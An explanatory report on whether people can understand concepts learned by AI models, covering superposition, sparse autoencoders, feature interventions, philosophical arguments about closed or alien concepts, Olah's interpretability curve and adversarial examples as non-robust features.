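# Alien abstractions and whether people can understand the concepts AI models learn

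## Learned representations and the hope of reading them

Chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest game-playing programs are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a network's internal workings to try to explain how it does what it does. Much of its success so far has come from finding components that track human concepts, such as French text or a particular bridge. A concept here is a way of grouping cases that supports prediction and inference, whether or not any person holds it. A network that outperforms people may group cases in ways that no person has thought of. Asking whether such concepts exist, and whether people could learn them, requires first knowing what researchers find inside networks.

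Developers train a neural network's weights rather than writing them by hand. They choose the network's layout and the data, set the weights to random values, and run a procedure that compares the network's output on each batch of examples with the desired output and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network can translate a sentence or recognise a dog. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah, who led interpretability work at OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Anthropic, asks how these systems do things that no human knows how to program directly. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, borrows Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that people who look inside them see "vast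 matrices of billions of numbers".

### Activations and directions

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input. When the network processes a piece of text or an image, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Each position in the list is a neuron. In a layer with 512 neurons, an activation is a list of 512 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 512-dimensional space. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that tracks something and affects what the model does.

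Most researchers start by looking for directions in a model's activations. In older word models, which turn each word into a list of numbers, taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction in the space stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises the idea by treating an activation as a sum of features. Each feature has its own direction, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. The paper argues that networks are likely to represent features this way because they consist mostly of weighted sums, and a later layer can pick out anything that lies along a direction with a single weighted sum. The network may still need a complicated computation to work out that a feature is present, even though it stores the result simply, as a direction.

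The evidence for this picture is good in some cases but patchy overall. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen" on an early test, but fewer than 30% on a larger one. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction captures. The survey concludes that "features are directions" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

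Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. They tried to read the state of the board from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. Probes that classified discs as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, which seemed to be evidence against the idea that the network represents concepts as directions in its activations. Probes that classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent were 99% accurate. The network did represent the board in a simple form, but it grouped discs in a way that researchers had not tried at first.

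### Three features in two dimensions

Some neurons in a network track one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

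A small example shows how a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and the network needs to keep track of three features: French text, computer code and recipes. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but the network can instead use three directions 120 degrees apart. French is (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and recipes are (−0.5, −0.87). The network can read a feature back by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing any negative result with zero.

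| Present in the input | Activation (A, B) | Raw reading: French, code, recipe | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Code only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the reading is exact, because the overlap produces only negative numbers, which the last step discards. When two are present, the right features show up at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so a French recipe with code in it is represented the same way as an empty page. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to make the point that no method of reading could tell those two cases apart.

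The scheme works well when features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in one input out of a hundred, then about 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain exactly one, and all three appear together in one input in a million. Neuron A goes up for French and down for both code and recipes, while neuron B goes up for code, down for recipes and does not respond to French, so neither neuron means anything by itself.

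Some overlap is unavoidable. According to Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps between d directions of length one in m dimensions, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least d(d − m)/m. For three directions in two dimensions, that minimum is 1.5. The wheel's six ordered pairs each contribute a quarter, which adds up to exactly 1.5, so no other arrangement has a smaller total.

Small networks, at least, find such arrangements on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it kept all five, and if they were also equally important, their directions formed a regular pentagon. These results don't settle whether large models do the same, and Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what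 to generalize to real networks".

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron turns on for only one situation, the average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is about 0.8. If it turns on for two, the error is about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

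### How a sparse autoencoder pulls features apart

The three directions in the toy case were known in advance, but in a trained network nobody knows the directions or how many there are. Researchers can instead collect many activations and look at the shape they form. In the toy case, if the two-neuron activations from thousands of inputs are plotted, the dots fall along three spokes, one for each feature, because nearly every input has at most one feature present.

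A sparse autoencoder does this in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many to plot. It is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder assigns a strength to every feature, setting negative strengths to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, then adds the results together with a constant offset. Training reduces both the gap between this sum and the original activation and the total of the strengths. Penalizing the total strength makes the solution sparse. Without that penalty, the autoencoder could use small amounts of every feature to describe each activation, and the features would be no more meaningful than the neurons.

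The encoder is deliberately crude. In the row of the table where French and code occur together, a more powerful method could find the sparsest explanation that fits, which is French and code at full strength with no recipe, and so recover both exactly. Bricken and colleagues tried such methods but worried that they might be "too strong" and recover features that the network's later layers cannot use, whereas an autoencoder does roughly the kind of arithmetic that a layer does.

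Their test model was very small, with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries, and focused on one with 4,096. Researchers have since scaled up the method. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Such counts need careful interpretation because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million entries were ever active in a 34-million-entry dictionary for that model, and that many entries in large dictionaries probably overlap.

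A harder limit is that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that works only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. On the wheel, if French and code only ever appeared together, and always equally strongly, the dots would lie along the recipe spoke and along a line pointing directly away from it. An autoencoder would then find two features, recipe and French-with-code. These would describe the data well, but they may not be the features the network uses when it encounters French alone.

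### Reading a feature and intervening on it

One way to test a guess about what an autoencoder feature tracks is to check whether the feature fires when the guess predicts it should and stays inactive otherwise. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that they took to track Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. The feature was less reliable at detecting every instance of Arabic script. It missed several cases of the prefix "al-", where a separate Arabic feature fired instead.

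A feature can pass this check and still play no part in what the model does. Probes have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that a simple probe can detect a wide range of input properties in an untrained network with random weights, even though nothing in the network uses them. Lee and colleagues accordingly distinguish the claim that a feature has formed in the activations from the claim that later computation relies on it, which the literature often conflates. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that a classifier may cleanly separate the cases of a concept even when there is no consistent direction along which one could manipulate it.

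The other check is to change the feature, leave everything else as it was, run the rest of the network and see whether behaviour changes as the guess predicts. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and the only predictions that improved were for punctuation shared with other scripts. Anthropic did the reverse with a much larger model, a version of Claude. Amodei describes how its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

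Interventions give stronger evidence, but they can also have little effect. Shi and colleagues cite a study of neurons that detect French. Switching one off raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently had other ways of handling French. Their survey also reports a control in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

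### The microscope

If interpretability tools worked well enough, people could use them to learn from a model as well as to check it. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, reports an idea of Olah's called microscope AI. Instead of building a system that acts in the world, people would train a model only to predict, on a large body of data, and use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned. People, or some automated process, would then act on that knowledge. Olah's example is Google Translate, which currently takes a sentence and returns a translation. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate, so that users learned more about languages. Hubinger stresses that this is his own interpretation of Olah, and adds that Olah thought microscopes unlikely to compete with systems that act. Olah himself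 said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he found the idea beautiful, but that it was harder to achieve than the alternatives and probably less competitive.

The hope of reading learned representations assumes that somebody will understand what the tools find. People have understood the examples so far, partly because of how researchers chose them. Bricken and colleagues could test the Arabic feature because they already knew what Arabic script was and could write a formula to detect it. They say they picked features that were easy to test this way, and that even "text about fantasy games" would be difficult to detect with a formula. The Othello researchers raised accuracy from 75% to 99% by trying another grouping, which they already knew because they understand games.

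When nobody has a guess about what a feature represents, the reading test cannot start, because there is nothing to compare the feature's firing with. An intervention will show that the model's output changes, but not what the changes have in common. Someone may label the feature with the closest available word, which may be wrong. Perhaps such features only need a better guess. But according to Hubinger, Olah himself expected models somewhere past human level to move towards concepts that are crisp but alien. If the knowledge inside models is not in a form that people can understand, it is unclear what remains of the hope of reading them, whether to learn from them or to check that they are safe.

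## What it would mean for a concept to be beyond human understanding

People may call an AI system alien because it has abilities they lack, pursues goals they do not share, or produces ideas that no research community would have thought of. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that people could still understand all of this once someone described the goals or explained the ideas. They are interested in a stronger possibility, that a language model "may represent and use distinctions for which no adequate concept exists" among people.

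A concept beyond human understanding could be one that nobody has formed yet or one that nobody ever could. Researchers have no standard terms for this difference, so the four terms here are this report's own. An unnamed concept is one that people have no word for but can learn. An oversized concept is one whose parts people can follow but which no one can hold in mind as a whole. A closed concept is one that no one could grasp, however well someone taught it. A degraded grasp is a human approximation of a concept that gets some cases right and others wrong. People can have a degraded grasp of an unnamed or oversized concept, and perhaps even of a closed one.

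### Smells, exceptions and grue

Smells are a good test of whether people can learn concepts they have no word for, because people recognise many more smells than they can name. Pierucci and colleagues note that some languages make smells much easier to name than others. They also describe a neural network that learned a map of smells from molecules, which preserves the perceptual relationships between the smells. Suppose one region of such a map includes the smells of certain cellars, beetroots and wet stones, and English has no word for it. A researcher could give a volunteer samples from inside and outside the region, correct the mistakes, and then try new samples. If the volunteer sorts the new ones correctly, they have learned the concept, and someone can coin a word for it.

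If the volunteer never does better than chance, the cause may be a limit of human smell rather than of human understanding. Electronic noses detect gases with arrays of sensors quite unlike ours, and a network trained on their readings may group smells by differences that people cannot smell. A person could still learn to read the instrument and work out what the groups have in common.

The oversized case is easier to construct. A rule might sort a million cases and have 10,000 exceptions, each stated in one line, with no pattern among them. Anyone could understand any single line, but at 40 lines to a page the exceptions would fill 250 pages, and nobody could keep them all in mind. Someone who knew only the main rule would have a degraded grasp of the concept. They would be right 99% of the time but wrong about every exception, which would matter a great deal if the exceptions were patients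 for whom a drug is dangerous. If they could look up the exceptions, they would get every case right, but they would still see one line at a time and would be unlikely to notice a conclusion that depends on lines 212, 4,070 and 9,318 together.

According to *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), one could in principle convert any neural network into a large decision tree made entirely of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. The paper also predicts that people could not understand concepts requiring an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. This claim is less convincing, because IQ scores rank people against one another and nobody has a way of assigning one to a concept.

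The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a stranger case, "grue", in the 1950s. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, and nobody expects those emeralds to be blue.

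The date in grue's definition is a weak objection to the concept, because green can also be defined using a date. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, blue before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen if not", and would think green was the concept whose definition needed a date.

Though grue looks very alien, it has a name and a one-sentence definition that anyone can apply. But people have no reason to expect patterns involving it to hold in new cases. If a model's accurate predictions turned out to rest on a category as odd as grue, people could state the category exactly and still have no idea why it worked. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests this could happen because there may be many ways of dividing up the world, and the ones that seem natural to people may depend heavily on human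 needs and brains.

Closed concepts are hard to test this way because nobody can produce an example of one. In *Interrogative Closure*, the philosopher Colin McGinn makes the same point about questions that people are unable to ask, because finding one would require understanding a formulation that, by hypothesis, people cannot understand. However, people can point at something without understanding it.

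### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues build their account on this difference. For a particular model, M is the set of all distinctions it represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. The rest, X = M \ H, is the "xeno-semantic space", and its members are xeno-representations. Because H is defined as part of M, the scheme leaves out any human concept that the model lacks.

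They then distinguish designating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers designate a representation by specifying which internal structure they are studying, either by giving its coordinates or by describing a procedure that finds, measures and changes it. They interpret it by explaining, in human terms, which distinction it encodes. Anthropic's researchers did both for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, since they could amplify it and knew that it tracked the bridge.

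Researchers might be able to detect and manipulate a feature without fully understanding the concept it represents. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late branch that changes the result of a program, and a picture in which the object that first catches the eye turns out to be background. Someone might label this feature "an expectation that is later revised". That fits all five cases, but the model may be grouping them by some more exact relation, in which case the label would give only an imperfect understanding of the concept. Researchers could still find the feature, record when it fires and measure the effect of amplifying it. The example is hypothetical, as are all the xeno-representations in the paper.

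Designation is a sensible reply to the worry that talk of incomprehensible concepts must be empty, because "whatever feature 48,213 tracks" refers to something definite even if nobody can say what it is. But the definition of X is loose because it depends on which human concepts are available. X could contain unnamed, oversized and closed concepts alike, and it shrinks whenever someone learns a new one. The paper's first example of a possible xeno-representation is a feature that makes distant parts of a text more likely to share a spelling pattern. Pierucci and colleagues say that people could describe this regularity completely, so it is hard to see why it belongs in X.

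In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish machine concepts that people lack but could learn, given effort or a good explanation, from "alien concepts", which are effectively untranslatable into human terms. They think interpretability research would be in serious trouble if models relied heavily on alien concepts, but that learnable ones would only slow the work.

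### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that more distinctions are possible inside a model than people can describe. Let Z be the set of all possible activations at one layer. They define a property as any set of these activations, such as all those whose third number is positive, or a random scattering of points. The argument compares the number of properties with the number of descriptions.

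A description is a finite string of symbols, such as a sentence, a formula or a computer program. One can number all such strings by listing them from shortest to longest, with strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Infinite sets that can be numbered this way are called countable. Each string describes at most one property, so the describable properties are countable too.

Now suppose that the numbers in an activation can vary continuously, so that Z is infinite. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the subsets of a set always outnumber its members, and it follows that the properties of Z do not fit on any numbered list. To see why, choose a sequence of different states and ask which of them each described property contains:

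| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | **yes** | no | yes | no | … |
| Description 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes | … |
| Description 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no | … |
| Description 4 | no | yes | no | **no** | … |
| New property | no | yes | no | yes | … |

The new property reverses each answer on the diagonal. It differs from the first description's property on state 1, from the second's on state 2, and so on, so no description on the list picks it out. Someone could extend the language by naming this property, but the same construction would then produce another property that the extended language cannot describe.

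The proof is sound, but it establishes very little about AI models. The same reasoning shows that most sets of temperatures have no description, yet a thermostat uses only one set, the temperatures below its setting, which is easy to describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept the general point. They say that most collections of states are arbitrary and should not count as representations, which must track some regularity across contexts and take part in the model's computation. They write that it is an empirical question whether trained models contain any representations that people cannot interpret. They also cite theorems showing that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, whether or not people would find those functions intelligible, but these theorems also concern what networks could represent, not what they do represent.

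Any property that a trained model uses has a finite description, because the model's weights and program together provide one. If a later layer responds to some property of the activations, the part of the model that computes the response specifies that property exactly. So a trained model can't be using a property that has no finite description.

Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many possible states and the comparison of infinities does not apply. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this and recast the argument as one about the length of descriptions. A property is in principle only a list of states, so N possible states give 2^N properties. Two neurons that can only be on or off have four states and 16 properties. A layer of 512 neurons, each holding a 16-bit number, has 2^8,192 states. Picking out a typical property of that layer would take about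 2^8,192 bits (a number with more than 2,400 digits), so nobody could write the description down.

The properties that a trained model uses are far simpler than that. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits, so every distinction it makes has a description not much longer than the weights themselves. That is still far too long for a person to read. The practical question is how much shorter an accurate description can be, and counting properties does not help answer it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a rough threshold. They say a human-understandable explanation should be in natural language or another readable format, and its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not grow with the number of inputs it covers.

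What remains after the counting argument therefore mostly concerns oversized concepts. Pierucci and colleagues' explanation for why nobody has found a clear xeno-representation so far is that researchers mostly look for concepts they already have, or judge what they find by whether they can label it. This is a fair criticism of the search, but it would apply equally if there were no xeno-representations to find.

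### Minds with built-in limits

The case for concepts that are closed to human minds comes mostly from the philosophy of mind. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn says that a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons exist all the same, so a mind's inability to conceive of something is no evidence that it doesn't exist. McGinn draws on Noam Chomsky, who distinguished problems that human minds can solve from mysteries that they can't, and on Jerry Fodor, who took a similar view of the mind's built-in powers and limits. He also cites Thomas Nagel's argument that there may be properties people can never grasp.

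Closure is different from being unable to perceive something. People cannot see infrared light, but they have a concept of it because they can infer what they do not see. McGinn imagines a mind that cannot do this because all its ideas are copies of things it has perceived. It could never conceive of atoms, so it might notice the things they explain but would always be puzzled by them.

McGinn thinks that people are in this position with consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but that people cannot come to understand it. Introspection shows them their experiences but not what links those experiences to the brain. Looking at the brain reveals only things arranged in space, and he thinks no spatial arrangement could make the link intelligible. He also thinks people cannot reach the property by inference. They formed the concept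 of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects, but he argues that this method introduces only what is needed to explain physical observations, which do not include consciousness. He concludes that the property is real but closed to us. Greater intelligence would not help, he adds, so long as our descendants still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

Even a small, simple concept can be closed to people in this way. McGinn says that the experiences bats have when they echolocate are simple, but that people cannot conceive of them because people do not have them. He also distinguishes problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that only some minds cannot solve, such as arithmetic for armadillos. If an AI model counts as a mind, the concepts it uses could be closed only to some minds, since the model itself has them.

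McGinn's argument rests on the premises that human minds form concepts in particular ways and that those ways leave something out. The first is hard to dispute, but the second does not follow from it, because a device with a fixed and simple design, such as an ordinary computer, can have an enormous range. McGinn argues for the second premise only in the case of consciousness, largely by inviting readers to try to imagine a property of the brain that would remove the mystery. Failing to imagine something is weak evidence that it is unimaginable. John Locke thought the true science of matter was permanently beyond human reach, and McGinn himself says that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

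It is also unclear how McGinn's argument would apply to features in a neural network. Researchers can compute a feature's value for any input, and nothing about the feature depends on having a particular kind of experience. Such features could still be closed to us in McGinn's sense, but his best argument for closure relies on something peculiar to consciousness. Difficulty explaining a concept today is weak evidence that people could never understand it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical physicist who arrives in 500 AD with some electronics and would probably have a very hard time explaining how they work. People then had the same kind of brains as those who later learned electronics in school, but they lacked the background.

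### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asks what could count as evidence that another creature's concepts are wholly unlike ours. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories through which a person or culture understands the world. Davidson ties schemes to languages, so two speakers have different schemes only if one's language does not translate into the other's. To say that a creature has a completely alien scheme, we would then need some reason to think it has a language at all, other than having translated some of it.

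One of the two accounts of language Davidson considers is that a language is whatever organises the world or experience. But we can only organise something that has parts. A person can arrange the shirts and shoes in a closet, but would be baffled if told to leave them alone and organise the closet itself. If an alien language sorts the same kinds of things as ours, much of it should be translatable.

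The other candidate is that a language, or the theory expressed in it, must fit the evidence. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence is just being true. A completely alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable. But we have no understanding of truth in another language apart from translation. On the logician Alfred Tarski's account, which Davidson adopts, a theory of truth for German must produce results like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Without translation, we have no way to say that the alien's sentences are true.

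A natural reply is that differences between languages might accumulate. Perhaps English speakers could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson answers that we would have to rely on our own translation of what the Saturnians said to know that they were translating Plutonian. If our translation implied that they were translating something unintelligible, we might begin to doubt the translation.

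This is a strong argument against the possibility of a mind that shares nothing with ours. It is much weaker against the possibility that matters here, a model that shares most human concepts but also has a few that people cannot grasp. Davidson allows that one language may have predicates that match nothing in another, and says we can make sense of such local failures against a background of successful translation. With a language model trained largely on human writing, we would have plenty of that background.

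Davidson's argument also depends on treating concepts as something that comes with language. A feature in a network is not a sentence that anyone holds true, and researchers have evidence of what it does that doesn't depend on translation. An abstract of *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) raises a different objection, that Davidson equivocates when he infers from the absence of untranslatable languages that there are no alternative conceptual schemes.

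Davidson's demand for evidence is still useful. To show that a pattern in a network is a concept and not an arbitrary collection of states, researchers would have to find at least some of the predictions it supports, and they would then understand it a little. So they would have at least a degraded grasp of any closed concept they identified, and nobody could establish that a model has a concept that people don't grasp at all.

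### Languages with a different structure

Eklund (2024), in *Alien Structure*, takes a position between McGinn's and Davidson's. He argues that alien languages are possible, and that people should be alert to the possibility that one of them would describe reality best. He also leaves open that familiar and alien languages might describe it equally well. In his sense, a language is alien because of its structure rather than its vocabulary. *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), a handout for one of his talks, defines a language as alien relative to another if it has kinds of resources the other lacks, such as grammatical categories or ways of combining expressions.

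This is a demanding standard. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund discusses a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has no word for the moon but has a verb that means something like "to moon". "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". He considers this strange but not alien, because we already have verbs. A clearer case starts with a simple language that has names, predicates such as "is red", and the words "and", "or" and "not". A language that also has "every" and "some" is alien to it by his definition, because it can make a kind of general claim that the simpler language cannot express.

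The example suggests why alien structure need not mean closure. A speaker of the simple language could presumably learn "every" from examples and practice, even though no sentence in that language translates it. Eklund's position requires only that languages can differ in the kinds of things they can express, while McGinn's requires that some mind be unable to learn the extra kind. That is a claim about learners and needs separate evidence. Davidson is right that the speaker would need some common ground to start from.

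Interpretability researchers may already be encountering concepts that their labels can't express. They usually label a feature with a word or phrase, as if it were simply true or false of each input. No label of that kind can express the circle that some models use to represent the days of the week, though simple geometry can. A model could also use structures that even current mathematics can't express well. The definition of an alien language has no bearing on whether people could extend mathematics to describe them.

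### Pen, paper and computers

The boldest answer to McGinn comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop a version of this idea by analogy with computing. Just as any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, some intelligences may be able to understand any other intelligence in the same class. Their Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence is human-understandable, and the weak version replaces "everything" with "most". They offer no argument for either version. They also leave to future work what would put two intelligences in the same class, so it is hard to know which AI models the principle covers.

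One weakness of the analogy is that running a program is different from understanding it. In principle, a person could carry out a neural network's calculations by hand. A typical language model with 7 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce a word or part of a word, so at ten seconds each this would take about 2,200 years. At the end, the person would know which word the model produced but not why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a complete record of this kind the "straightforward explanation". It is always available and amounts to a proof that the input leads to the output, but they do not consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

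Deutsch's side of the argument therefore depends on every important concept having an explanation compact or well organised enough for a person to take in. It is not enough that people can follow any procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this, and their optimism assumes that people have good, concise explanations as well as time, memory devices and other tools.

Someone who can't remember the 10,000 exceptions can write them down and still apply the rule perfectly, or a team can divide them up and memorize a share each. But it would be odd to say that either method puts the whole concept in one person's mind. Mathematicians are already in this position with some very long proofs, which they have good reason to accept even though no one person has understood every step.

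Computers can search for a simpler description of a concept as well as store it. Suppose a concept has 10,000 exceptions, and a program discovers that 9,900 of them follow from a dozen smaller rules. A person can learn the dozen rules and keep a list of the remaining hundred exceptions. Only the original description was too long to learn. If the exceptions have no pattern, the program can't shorten the list, and people can only look them up.

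McGinn could accept all of this and reply that a closed concept is different, because the obstacle is a limit on the kinds of concepts people can form, which more paper does not change. Instruments have overcome some obstacles that looked similar by turning things people cannot sense, such as infrared light, into readings they can reason about. This does not refute McGinn, because he already counts infrared as something people can conceive of. He would need to point to a property that remained out of reach after people had used every available instrument and inference, and he has argued for only one such property.

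Researchers will often find it hard to tell which kind of concept they are facing. If they locate a feature, measure it for years and still cannot explain it, the concept may be closed or oversized, or they may not have found the right description. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary set of data, so failing to find a compact description after a long search does not show that none exists.

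## Why more capable learners might form concepts people cannot grasp

If some AI models have concepts that people cannot easily learn, they are most likely models that outperform people. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reproduces a graph Olah drew of this idea, which plots how easily people can understand a model against the model's strength, and describes its four stages. The simplest models, which only multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that do not quite match the real thing. Models near human performance are easier to understand because they have crisp concepts much like ours. Stronger models become harder to understand again as their concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly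 alien.

Olah's evidence for the rise in the middle of the graph was that he had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. He later described a longer sequence. A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no layers between input and output, and very hard to understand if it has one. Larger networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier to understand than the one-layer network. AlexNet has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and InceptionV1 has more. He called these observations unsystematic and wrote that people "shouldn't take this graph too seriously", since he had made it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition.

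He also listed other possible causes. InceptionV1 and AlexNet learned from a harder set of images than the digit readers did, which may have stopped them from memorising quirks of individual examples. Features that come from memorising seem harder to interpret. Larger networks may also have less superposition. If either explanation is right, the rise in the middle of the graph does not show that stronger models have more human concepts, and gives no reason to expect a fall later.

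The pattern may also apply only to images. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Neel Nanda doubts that it holds for language models, pointing out that those with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones. Even for images, an experiment with human volunteers found that none of nine newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

The last stage of Olah's graph, where stronger models become harder to understand, was a conjecture from the start. When someone asked Olah where the Go program AlphaGo Zero belonged on the graph, he said he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort, and expected the downward slope to consist of very useful concepts that take more and more work to master. On this reading, the alien concepts would be unnamed or oversized,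 and the graph doesn't imply that any would be closed to people. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the account of Olah's views, thinks the slope may turn downward only because the graph was drawn on the assumption that people interpret models without help. People working with AI assistants might go on understanding stronger models. The case for the last stage therefore depends on general arguments about learning.

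### Training rewards prediction alone

Ordinary training rewards a network for reducing error, whether or not people can understand the concepts it uses. The network will therefore use any pattern that helps, including ones that look meaningless to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to an image classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

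Ilyas and colleagues drew their evidence from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. In a famous case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alteration often changes a pattern that people cannot see but that really does help predict the label. Many researchers had regarded such errors as malfunctions.

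"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful and robust features for a classifier with two classes. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted so that it averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning f is higher on average for dogs than for cats. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every image. Suppose f averages 0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats. It helps the classifier a little, but if an invisible change can shift it by 0.5, an attacker can lower the average for dogs to −0.3, and the feature then counts as evidence for the wrong animal. Useful features that fail in this way are called non-robust.

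To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They gave each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a new label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered each photograph very slightly until an ordinary network classified it under the new label, and added it to the training set with that label. Then they trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment with a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

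| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

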